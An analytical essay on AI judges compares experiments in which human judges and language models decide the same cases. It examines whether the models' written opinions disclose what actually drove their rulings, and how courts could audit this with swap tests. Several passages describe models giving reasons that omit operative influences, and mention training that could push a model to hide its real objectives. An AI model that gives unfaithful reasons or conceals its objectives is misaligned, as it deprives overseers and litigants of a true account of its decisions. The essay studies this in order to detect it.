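*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) gave US federal judges the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. The defendant had run an army that supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an allied armed group in Bosnia that he knew was attacking civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Both sides agreed that he had to be acquitted if the law required his help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, so the only question on appeal was whether the law required this.

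The judges had just under an hour. They received an agreed statement of facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. Some judges received a precedent that rejected the "specific direction" requirement, which supported the conviction. The others received one that mentioned the requirement approvingly, which supported an acquittal. A lawyer could find respectable grounds for setting either precedent aside, so neither was decisive.

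The experimenters also varied whether the defendant was a remorseful Croat or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. According to the prosecution's brief, the Serb had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. None of this was relevant to the legal definition of aiding and abetting. Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

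In the decisions listed in Spamann and Kloehn's *Online Appendix* (2026), 13 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction (87%), but only 7 of 17 upheld the Croat's (41%). The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld the conviction in 11 of 18 cases (61%) when the precedent supported it and in 9 of 14 (64%) when the precedent opposed it.

None of the judges gave the defendant's character as a reason. They wrote about the statute, the precedent and the consequences of a broad or narrow rule. One judge came closest when upholding the Croat's conviction, noting that he had failed to condemn the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", but that judge was dismissing the remorse as irrelevant.

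The appendix prints every judge's reasons and records whether the judge discussed the precedent and followed it.

| What the precedent supported | Defendant | Judges who discussed it | Judges who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Serb | 5 | 5 |
| Conviction | Croat | 6 | 3 |
| Acquittal | Croat | 3 | 1 |
| Acquittal | Serb | 6 | 1 |

Every judge who discussed the pro-conviction precedent in the Serb's case followed it, and one called it "persuasive and authoritative". In the Croat's case, one judge treated the question as still open, and another pointed out that the defendant in the precedent had been at the scene of the crime. These are all legitimate arguments that lawyers commonly use. The sample is too small to prove that the defendant changed how judges read the precedent, but the pattern is what a legal realist would expect.

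### How much the experiment proves

A difference between two groups of judges doesn't show which judges were influenced. If the 45-point figure is right, at least 45 in every 100 rulings would have been different with the other defendant, and the opinions in those cases left out a factor that affected the ruling. The other opinions may have been complete. The judges who omitted the defendant's character may not have known that it affected them, so they weren't necessarily hiding anything.

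The figure is uncertain. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, because their written reasons support the opposite one. Posner and Saran ran a regression on a corrected version of the data and estimated the difference at 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61.

The two defendants also differed in several ways, including nationality, remorse and later career, so the experiment can't show which detail mattered. Posner and Saran note that remorse would be legally relevant if a judge took it as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent, though no judge said this.

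The reasons were also short, averaging 93 words, and a few judges wrote nothing usable. One judge deferred to the trial court for lack of time and added that the outcome could have been completely different under normal conditions. With clerks, colleagues and several weeks, a judge might notice an improper influence and resist it, but might also write a more polished opinion that doesn't mention the influence.

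### Weaker effects in larger and later experiments

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. A journal published the study in 2021 as *Judges in the Lab*. Some judges outside the United States received a third precedent, a disguised version of the real decision in which the tribunal had acquitted the defendant on the same facts.

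Even so, judges with this precedent upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent supported conviction (*p* = 0.16). Changing the defendant made a difference of nine points (*p* = 0.06). Chance could explain either result, though it is less likely to explain the second. The 299 judges include the Americans from the first experiment, so the defendant presumably mattered less to judges from the other six countries than the nine-point average suggests.

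Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the strongest acquittal precedent lowered the rate of upheld convictions by 11 percentage points. That is more than the six-point drop among all judges, but it could still be due to chance. Most judges who cited a precedent would apparently have ruled the same way if the file had contained the opposite one.

The judges also had to choose a prison sentence, and the instructions included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. The correlation was weak (0.16) but unlikely to be due to chance.

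Spamann and colleagues don't conclude that precedent never matters. When the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court followed it, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. Everyone understood what that decision required, and a lower court that ignored it would have been reversed. The precedents in the experiment came from the same tribunal that was hearing the appeal, so no higher court would have reversed a ruling that ignored them.

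Another experiment found no sympathy effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges the car accident case that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-5. A passenger was severely injured while a friend was driving, and her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

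The experimenters told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule points to the state in which the accident happened. They told others that they sat in South Dakota, where a vaguer standard points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived at the time. They also made either the passenger or the driver more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

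The judges didn't favour the likeable party, but they didn't reliably follow the law either. The experimenters counted 52% of the rulings as correct (10 of 13 under the Wyoming rule and 22 of 48 under the South Dakota standard). Under the South Dakota standard, they applied the cap in 6 of 23 cases where the law seemed to require it and in 9 of 25 where it didn't.

If the judges disliked the cap, that would explain much of this. Only 31% of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran read the opinions of the 17 South Dakota judges who awarded full damages when they apparently shouldn't have. None of these judges mentioned the cap. Nine wrote that the two people lived in different states, which had become true only after the accident.

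That could be an honest mistake. Judges made it in 9 of the 23 cases where it helped to avoid the cap and in at least 5 of the 25 where it helped to impose the cap. These numbers are too small to show whether the judges were confused or had a motive. Posner and Saran also doubt that all of these rulings were errors, because the South Dakota standard lists several factors and arguably lets a judge give more weight to the place of the accident.

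Some judges were more open. The two who avoided the cap in Wyoming both said so and relied on a public policy exception. Another judge, who applied the cap in South Dakota, added "a possible thought on the sympathy scale" and admitted that it wasn't a legal one. Human judges can evidently disclose such considerations when they are aware of them, and may find it easier when they can describe them in accepted legal terms, such as public policy.

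Other research suggests the first experiment wasn't a fluke. In *Heart Versus Head*, Rachlinski and colleagues (2015) examined whether judges can put aside their feelings about the people before them. In a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they concluded from experiments with thousands of American, Canadian and Dutch judges that emotions do matter.

### The same cases before language models

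Posner and Saran's replications allow a rough comparison between what changed the rulings and what the written reasons mentioned. The GPT-4o percentages come from repeated runs of one model, so they measure that model's stability, not how a population of AI judges would behave.

| War crimes appeal | Effect of changing the precedent | Effect of changing the defendant | Reasons that mention precedent |
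|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | 35 points | 61% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 22 points | None detectable | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told to weigh sympathy | None detectable | None detectable | 89% |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o's written reasons reflected what determined its rulings more accurately than the judges' reasons did. GPT-4o cited the precedent, which affected its rulings, and left out the defendant's character, which apparently did not. Its rulings resembled the decisions of the 91 American law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), which followed the law and not the students' sympathies.

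Still, although GPT-4o cited precedent in almost every opinion, most of its rulings would have been the same if the file had contained the opposite precedent. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when the precedent opposed them.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence of a gap between reasons and ruling. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too. The model often mentioned the Croat's reconciliation work and then dismissed it, and how sympathetic the defendant was still made no difference to its rulings. But the precedent also stopped making a detectable difference. Since 89% of the opinions still cited it, a reader would have had little sign that it had lost its effect.

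Another instruction changed GPT-4o's written reasons but apparently had no effect on its ruling. GPT-4o had upheld every conviction when the defendant was the Croat and the precedent supported conviction. Posner and Saran then told it to apply a particular legal philosophy, such as formalism or realism. They tried five philosophies, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a realist, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold distant supporters responsible, whereas it had previously relied on the text of the law.

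Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. This small change in role made the defendant's character affect the model's answers, but its written reasons never mentioned this influence. By their description, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the human judges did. Posner and Saran nevertheless say that the change made the model more like a human judge.

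GPT-5 did much better in the car accident case. It applied the law correctly in all 200 runs, across eight versions of the file. Its ruling changed whenever the governing law or the place of the accident required it to, and never changed with how likeable the parties were. These runs were in effect a series of swap tests, and they are some of the best evidence so far that the law an AI judge cites can be what determines its ruling. But they cover only one dispute, in which the legal answer could be worked out from a few facts.

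Other models were less consistent. The middle column below shows how often each reached the answer the experimenters considered correct in the car accident case.

| Decider | Followed the law in the car accident case | Favoured the sympathetic defendant in the war crimes appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | No, and at one setting it favoured the unsympathetic one |
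| GPT-4o | 90% | No |
| o4-mini | 79% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Not tested |
| Federal judges | 52% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | At one of two settings |

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character because it had read summaries of the longest documents, which may have dropped the subtle details. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their account of the experiment, because the details about the defendant appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The result may instead reflect a difference between the models.

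The car accident case also provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of disclosure by GPT-4o and human judges. GPT-4o wrongly awarded full damages in 21 South Dakota runs, and seven of those opinions gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. None of the 17 comparable opinions by human judges did. If a dislike of the cap influenced both, GPT-4o disclosed it more often, but still in only a third of its opinions.

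### The argument from parity

Volokh defends AI judges whose written reasons may not be their real ones by comparing them to human judges. He argues that courts accept human judges' rulings even though their opinions sometimes leave out what determined the ruling, so the same omission can't disqualify a machine.

The experiments support the factual premise that human judges also give unfaithful reasons. Anyone who would reject every AI judge because its opinions might be unfaithful has to explain why the same objection doesn't disqualify the judges in the war crimes experiment. The experiments don't establish that people and models omit influences equally often, because nobody has measured both on the same range of cues.

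A critic can accept all this and still hold an AI judge to a higher standard. Courts have tolerated unverifiable reasons from human judges partly because they had no alternative. They can check an AI judge's reasons by rerunning it on an altered case file, so their tolerance of defects they can't detect in human judges' reasons doesn't justify accepting the same defects in an AI judge's.

Posner and Saran argue that an AI judge that perfectly imitated human judges would respond to unstated considerations and then write opinions as if only the law had mattered. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge. On this view, new systems should avoid this human practice rather than copy it. They are also unsure that the models that follow the law more closely are better judges, since experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule that produces an unjust result.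 But a judge who does that for a good reason could say so in the opinion, as the two Wyoming judges did.

### One model in place of many judges

Even if an AI judge is on par with a human judge, a single model that replaces a whole court could spread its flaws across more cases. Human judges have different backgrounds and legal philosophies, and Posner and Saran suspect that a model can't reproduce this variety. A human judge who gives too much weight to clerks' notes affects only their own cases, but a model with the same habit would affect all of the court's cases.

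A model can make the same mistake every time. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, which was right under the South Dakota standard but wrong under the Wyoming rule. Ten of the 13 human judges who applied the Wyoming rule got it right. An appeal court could spot this error in the opinion, but it couldn't spot a preference for sympathetic defendants that way.

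Defenders of parity can reply that variety among judges doesn't reduce the number of rulings that hidden influences change. Suppose a model decides a court's 10,000 deposit cases a year, and a hidden preference for landlords changes 3% of its rulings. Landlords wrongly win 300 cases. If 100 human judges decide 100 cases each, and half have an equally strong hidden preference for landlords while the other half have one for tenants, landlords wrongly win 150 cases and tenants wrongly win 150. Either way, 300 people lose for a reason that no opinion mentions.

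The reply is correct about the number of people harmed but leaves out who they are. With the single model, tenants bear all of the errors, and landlords as a group have less reason to send their lists on time.

Human preferences don't always cancel out either. The judges in the first war crimes experiment leaned heavily in the same direction, and so did the judges who avoided the damages cap. If a whole profession shares a prejudice, replacing 100 judges with one model may not change the pattern of errors much.

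A court could restore some variety by assigning cases among several models. This might help with sympathy, because the models in the table above didn't all respond to the defendant in the same way. It might help less with the cap, because GPT-4o and both Llama models avoided it much as the human judges did. Posner and Saran suggest that these models may have absorbed the same view from their training data.

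Uniformity also has an advantage, because a habit that affects thousands of rulings by one model leaves a large, consistent record. Examiners are more likely to find it than one judge's quirk in 100 cases, and the court can then correct it everywhere at once. This helps only if somebody looks, and until then the errors accumulate faster than any single judge could make them.

### Panels and appeals

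The other objection to parity is that human judges don't work alone. The experiments tested individuals who couldn't consult anyone, whereas appeal judges sit with colleagues and trial judges can be overruled. Even if each judge's reasons are unreliable, colleagues or a higher court may catch improper influences.

Voting by itself wouldn't do this when judges share a leaning. If each judge upholds a conviction with probability *p*, and three judges vote independently, the probability that a majority upholds it is:

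*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For the Croat, the judges' original decisions give *p* = 0.41, so a panel would uphold his conviction about 37% of the time. For the Serb, *p* = 0.87, and a panel would uphold the conviction about 95% of the time. The difference between the defendants grows from 45 percentage points to 58 because majority voting amplifies a leaning that most judges share, while cancelling out errors that vary from judge to judge.

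Deliberation could limit unstated influences better than voting alone. A colleague might ask why the panel is following a precedent that it would have distinguished for a more likeable defendant, and a dissenting judge can publish the other side's best argument. The experiments didn't test deliberation, so they may overstate how often unstated influences decide real appeals. A court could imitate a panel with several AI judges, but copies of one model would tend to share the same biases, and would probably check one another less well than three people with different careers.

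Appeals are a stronger check on rulings than on the reasons written for them. The threat of reversal helps make trial judges follow the law where it is clear, whatever they privately prefer. But it does little to expose an influence that an opinion leaves out, whether a person or a model wrote the opinion.

A legal system can have human judges hear appeals from an AI judge, which largely removes this difference between people and machines. The difference returns if the court uses the same model at both levels. A human appeal judge who reads the deposit file may recognise the clerk's note as improper or give it no weight. But if the note influenced the model's ruling at trial, it will probably influence the same model's ruling on appeal.

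## Whether an opinion predicts or constrains later rulings

A lawyer whose client sent the list on day 36 will read the deposit opinion both to forecast how the AI judge will rule and to get it to rule the same way again. An opinion might serve only one of these purposes, because "bind" can mean either that an opinion predicts later rulings or that it influences them.

### Forecasting with and without the reasons

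Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it by having a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer. It then had to forecast the first model's answer about a similar patient, usually one whose profile differed in one or two details. It made one forecast without the explanation and one with it. The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

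(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator is the share of forecasts that were wrong without the explanation, so the gain is the net fraction of those errors that the explanation removes. A gain of 1 means every forecast becomes correct, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative gain means it makes forecasts worse.

Suppose a lawyer knows the first deposit case and its result, and tries to predict 200 later deposit rulings from their files. The lawyer can't tell whether the landlord won because a bill was outstanding or because a four-day delay seemed trivial, and gets 140 right. A colleague who has also read the opinion knows that the outstanding bill was the stated ground, predicts that landlords without one will lose, and gets 158 right. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the colleague made 30% fewer mistakes.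 This is a net figure, since the colleague could have corrected 25 of the lawyer's wrong predictions and made seven new mistakes.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects including diabetes, income, employees who quit and moral dilemmas in traffic. Five predictor models made the forecasts. Every tested model's explanations made the forecasts more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (gains of 11.0% to 36.5%). Among the commercial models, larger ones' explanations did not clearly help more.

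The gain varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% across models on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. A close legal case may be more like the dilemmas, because the AI judge has to weigh competing considerations.

### What a model's own explanation adds

A sensible explanation might improve forecasts whoever wrote it, by pointing out which facts usually matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced average gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the substitutes. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

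The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. Some of that knowledge could come from the reasoning text a model writes before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had an advantage over outside observers.

The advantage is consistent but small. An outsider's explanation of the same answer provided about nine-tenths of the gain. In the deposit example, a competent commentator who knew only the file and the result could have written a note that helped the lawyer nearly as much as the AI judge's opinion did. A high gain is therefore not enough to show that an opinion reports what produced the ruling.

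### Predictions by people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. The test with people used 50 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, each altered in seven ways, for example by changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Participants saw a "robot's" answer to the original question and guessed its answer to the altered one, first without its explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. The explanations came from GPT-4.

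Explanations improved the forecasts of both people and predictor models. The weaker of two predictor models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger about 15, because the stronger one already forecast fairly well without them. Similarly, an experienced housing lawyer would probably gain less from the deposit opinion than the tenant would.

These gains are larger than those in Mayne and colleagues' study, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. On one type of question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from chance. It could abstain when the first answer gave no basis for a guess, which may explain the low score, and part of its gain may come from abstaining less often. An explanation of a factual answer can also show what the model treats as true about the subject, which would help predict its answer to any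 related question.

Both studies found that explanations help on average, and that they don't need to record the model's reasoning to help. Hong and Roth found that explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they gave predictors the reasoning text instead of the explanation. An AI judge that rules first and writes its opinion afterwards might therefore still produce opinions that lawyers can use, although neither study tested legal opinions.

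### How a useful opinion can leave out a cue

Suppose that 20 of the 200 later deposit files contain a clerk's note that changes the ruling. The opinion doesn't mention such notes, so the colleague relying on it gets all 20 wrong. The gain is still 30%, because the opinion describes the ground that matters in most of the other files. If the opinion had disclosed that these notes affect rulings, the colleague could have looked for them and got 178 files right, for a gain of 63%. A simulatability score alone wouldn't show that the opinion had omitted the notes' influence.

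The omission might not cause wrong forecasts. If clerks wrote notes mainly for landlords who were waiting for bills, an outstanding bill would predict rulings that the notes had caused. The forecasts would fail only when the clerks' habits changed. Mayne and colleagues drew their similar questions from real data, which keeps the examples realistic but also preserves correlations like this one. A swap test removes them by changing only the note.

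Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations and 15.1% of those from the smallest Qwen model. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A lawyer who relied on its stated principle, which is neutral and easy to apply, would have predicted the wrong result.

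Most such failures did not involve hidden social bias. When models judged whether a person had a high income, their explanations were more often misleading about the effects of education and occupation, but not about the effects of sex, race or age. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they used the facts that mattered most. An AI judge could similarly misdescribe how much weight it gives a two-day delay, even when the file has no clerk's note.

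### Different rulings in identical cases

An opinion cannot help a lawyer predict a ruling that depends on chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by rerunning the questions many times. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explained only part of the shortfall.

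Chance may matter more in hard legal cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, with randomness settings at their minimum.

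Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1 did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, though its randomness setting was fixed at a higher level. One different answer in 20 counted as inconsistent, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers to many of their inconsistent questions were nearly unanimous. A lawyer who always predicts that an AI judge will rule for the landlord will be right 95% of the time if the judge does so in 19 of 20 runs, but only 70% of the time if it does so in 14.

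A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties, and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only that the models had weighed the arguments differently. In a commercial speech case, the models upheld the restriction when they found it no broader than necessary and struck it down when they found it too broad. Later lawyers could respectably rely on the reasons in either opinion, even though the same model might have published the opposite one.

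Newer models such as GPT-5 are steadier where the law is clear, as in the car accident case, but can still be inconsistent on close questions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected 65 refund, warranty and similar requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both approved and denied across four trial runs. When each request was run 34 more times, the model approved 24 of them between 25% and 75% of the time, though with a setting that allowed ordinary random variation.

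### Putting past decisions in the prompt

Yao and colleagues used these requests to test whether past decisions change a model's next one. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority, and showed the model three past cases with each request. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with facts that called for approval under the policy in strong cases and denial in weak ones. The researchers could then change the recorded outcomes without changing the facts.

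In one test, an Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. When given three weak past cases, such as a complaint about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, it never approved the refund if they were marked as denied and always did if they were marked as approved. DeepSeek's written reason for one of those approvals was that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not function. This is a normal application of the policy, although the recorded outcomes had changed the result.

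Across all the requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% without past cases. The table gives its approval rates with them.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Strong past cases | Weak past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No outcome shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

A lawyer would expect a company that had approved weaker claims to approve a stronger one, and the approval rate rose to 76.7% when the model saw such approvals. A lawyer would also expect a company that had denied stronger claims to deny a weaker one, and the rate fell to 6.4% when the model saw such denials. But approvals also fell, to 40.0%, when the model saw strong claims that had succeeded, even though approving a strong claim is no reason to reject a moderate one. The moderate claim may have looked poor by comparison. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model either learned from the strong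 cases what the moderate claim lacked or applied a stricter standard after seeing them.

Six other models decided the same requests. The middle column shows how much approvals rose when the outcomes changed from denied to approved. The last column shows the effect of replacing weak cases with strong ones when the model saw no outcomes.

| Model | Effect of past outcomes (points) | Effect of stronger past facts (points) |
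|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | None detected | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None detected | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None detected | −19.0 |

The largest models, Opus 5.5 and Sol, did not follow the past outcomes. This may have been correct, because their instructions were to apply the written criteria and did not make past decisions binding. A court would presumably instruct its AI judge to follow precedent, and the experiment doesn't show how these models would respond to that instruction.

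The study shows that past cases can affect a model even when they aren't supposed to. When researchers told DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions, changing the outcomes of those decisions still moved its approval rate by 29.1 points, compared with 39.0 without that instruction. Warning it that the records might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. If a court published thousands of deposit opinions with no precedential force, its software might still retrieve them as similar cases, and they could then influence later rulings.

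Errors in the records can spread in the same way. When a keyword search chose the past cases and the researchers reversed every stored outcome, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points toward the wrong outcomes. Accurate records didn't always help. On 39 requests for which three people had agreed on an answer, Opus 5.5 matched that answer 19.7 points less often when it saw retrieved cases with correct outcomes than when it saw no past cases. For Sol, the drop was 15.4 points.

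The effect of past outcomes depended on how closely the past cases resembled the new one. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes had no clearly detectable effect on DeepSeek's rulings. The deposit ruling might therefore help the day-36 landlord but do little for a landlord who was late because of a hospital stay, even if the stated reason covered both.

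### Whether the stated reason does the work

The past cases in this experiment included facts and an outcome but no reasons, so the results don't test Schauer's claim that a court commits itself by giving a reason. An examiner could test it by keeping the first case's facts and result and changing only the reason, from "the list came within two days of the bill" to "the landlord was still waiting for a bill on day 30". If the stated reason constrains the AI judge, the day-36 landlord should win more often with the second reason.

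The precedent affected GPT-4o's rulings in the war crimes experiment. This experiment comes closer to testing the influence of written reasons because its precedents were real decisions with full reasoning, though several models read only summaries of them. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings, and the precedent had the expected effect in 13 of the repetitions. The exception was GPT-4.1 at one setting, where it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported. It followed the precedent at another setting. The two precedents came from cases with different facts, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the reasons from that of the outcome.

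Following precedent also means recognising when it doesn't apply. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested whether models could identify significant distinctions between a current case and a precedent. The tasks gave them a hierarchy of legal factors, in which specific facts supported broader issues. Models did well on the simplest task and scored between 65% and 92% on one that required them to use the hierarchy. Their accuracy fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to combine the steps into a complete analysis.

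Some newer models probably do better, but the result points to a weakness in relying on precedent to restrain an AI judge. The judge could fail to apply a relevant precedent by distinguishing the first deposit case on the ground that the second landlord's carpet was a different colour. It could also follow that case when it shouldn't, because it failed to notice that the second landlord had never ordered a repair.

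### Rules, reasons and precedent in human decisions

Lawyers often assume that having to write reasons keeps judges closer to the law. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments. They asked whether people who must give reasons are less willing to depart from a rule in hard cases, where applying it seems unfair on the facts.

Katz and Zamir also tested whether one case affects the next. Some participants saw a precedent in which the court had departed from the rule in a hard case, and then decided an easy one. Others saw a precedent in which the court had followed the rule in an easy case, and then decided a hard one. In the deposit setting, the first design might use a precedent that excused a landlord who was in hospital, followed by the case of a landlord who simply forgot the deadline. The worry is that excusing the first landlord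 might weaken the rule for everyone. For each design, the study examined whether writing reasons changes the precedent's influence.

Their later study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compares people, including judges and other legal professionals, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons or supplying a precedent had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". The models also varied much less from one decision to the next than people did.

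This seems to conflict with the results on GPT-4o's use of precedent in the war crimes appeal. The most likely explanation is that the law was less settled in the war crimes appeal. The parties there disagreed about what the law required, so a precedent could answer the question. In Katz and Zamir's cases, a legal rule conflicted with a sense of fairness, and models that already followed the rule could hardly follow it more closely after reading a precedent.

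The instructions, however, made a large difference. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. A sentence in an AI judge's prompt could therefore constrain its rulings more than any published opinion. If the court changed that sentence without telling lawyers, even those who had read every deposit opinion might predict later rulings badly.

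### When the court replaces the model

When a court replaces its AI judge with a different model, it keeps its opinions, statutes and instructions but loses the old model's tendencies. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 chose the same party 79% of the time, and each agreed with Gemini 1.5 on 70% to 72% of the questions. Switching between these models would therefore have changed 21% to 30% of a court's rulings in cases like these, though some of those rulings would also have changed if the same model had been run again.

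Rulings can also change when the model's name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well leading models applied rules with chains of exceptions. Several results did not hold when the tests were repeated six weeks later with the same prompts. GPT-5.4, which had earlier failed some of the 74 construction scenarios, got all of them right. The paper promotes a rule engine as a more stable alternative, so its authors have an interest in emphasising such changes. Even so, an improvement like this would be awkward for a court, because people who had lost under the earlier version would have grounds to ask for a new hearing, and lawyers could no longer rely on that version's record.

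Switching to another supplier's model could also reverse a ruling. In one of the paper's scenarios, a 59-year-old veteran met the eligibility rules. GPT-5.4 found him eligible in all three runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 found him ineligible every time.

Changing the model may also change how much past decisions influence new ones. Past outcomes strongly influenced Claude Haiku 5.5's decisions but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.5's. Yao and colleagues recommend retesting the influence of past cases whenever the model changes.

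The old opinions could still help lawyers predict the new model's rulings. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, one model's explanation helped predict a second model's behaviour nearly as well as the second model's own explanation did. But this comparison included only cases in which both models had given the same answer. If the new model would have ruled for the tenant in the first deposit case, the opinion for the landlord may be a poor guide to how the new model will treat the day-36 list.

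## Ways to test the match or build it in

A court can remove one line from the deposit file and have an AI judge decide the case again with no memory of its earlier ruling. Nobody can do this with a human judge, and US courts generally won't even let parties ask human judges how they reached a decision. Barez and colleagues use this difference to defend a stricter standard for models than for people. They argue that we may inspect a model's internal activity, whereas we may not inspect people's thoughts at will. They add that training can push a model to hide its real objectives, and that people don't normally go through such training.

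### Auditing the deposit ruling

If the tenant asks for an audit, the examiner first needs the system exactly as it was on the day of the ruling, including the model version, the instructions, the randomness settings and the documents the search software retrieved. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the examiner will be testing a different judge.

The examiner then runs the unchanged file 100 times to get a baseline. Before altering anything, the examiner writes down how each change should affect the ruling according to the opinion, so that nobody can explain away a conflicting result later. The figures below are invented.

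| Version of the file | What the opinion implies | Landlord's wins in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Landlord wins | 82 |
| Clerk's note removed | Landlord wins as often as before | 55 |
| Bill arrives on day 20 | Tenant wins | 9 |
| Exception deleted from the statute | Tenant wins | 47 |
| Note removed and exception deleted | Tenant wins | 14 |

Across 100 runs of each version, the landlord wins 27 fewer times without the note. The 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 15 to 39 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The note was an operative ground that was missing from the opinion.

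Changing the date of the bill has the effect on the ruling that the opinion implies. The examiner has to change the date everywhere it appears, including in the landlord's letters. Otherwise, the AI judge may react to the contradiction between the dates instead of to the new date.

Deleting the exception changes the law so that the landlord should lose every run. The landlord still wins 47, and the last row suggests that the note accounts for most of these wins. The examiner should read the 47 opinions. If some still cite the deleted exception, the AI judge is relying on a rule that it learned in training or made up.

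Overall, the opinion gave a real reason but an incomplete one.

If such notes never hurt a landlord, about a third of the landlord's wins (27 of 82) depended on this note. The audit can't show whether the tenant's own case was one of them, and it would be unfair to make her prove that it was. The court could instead have someone decide the case again without the note.

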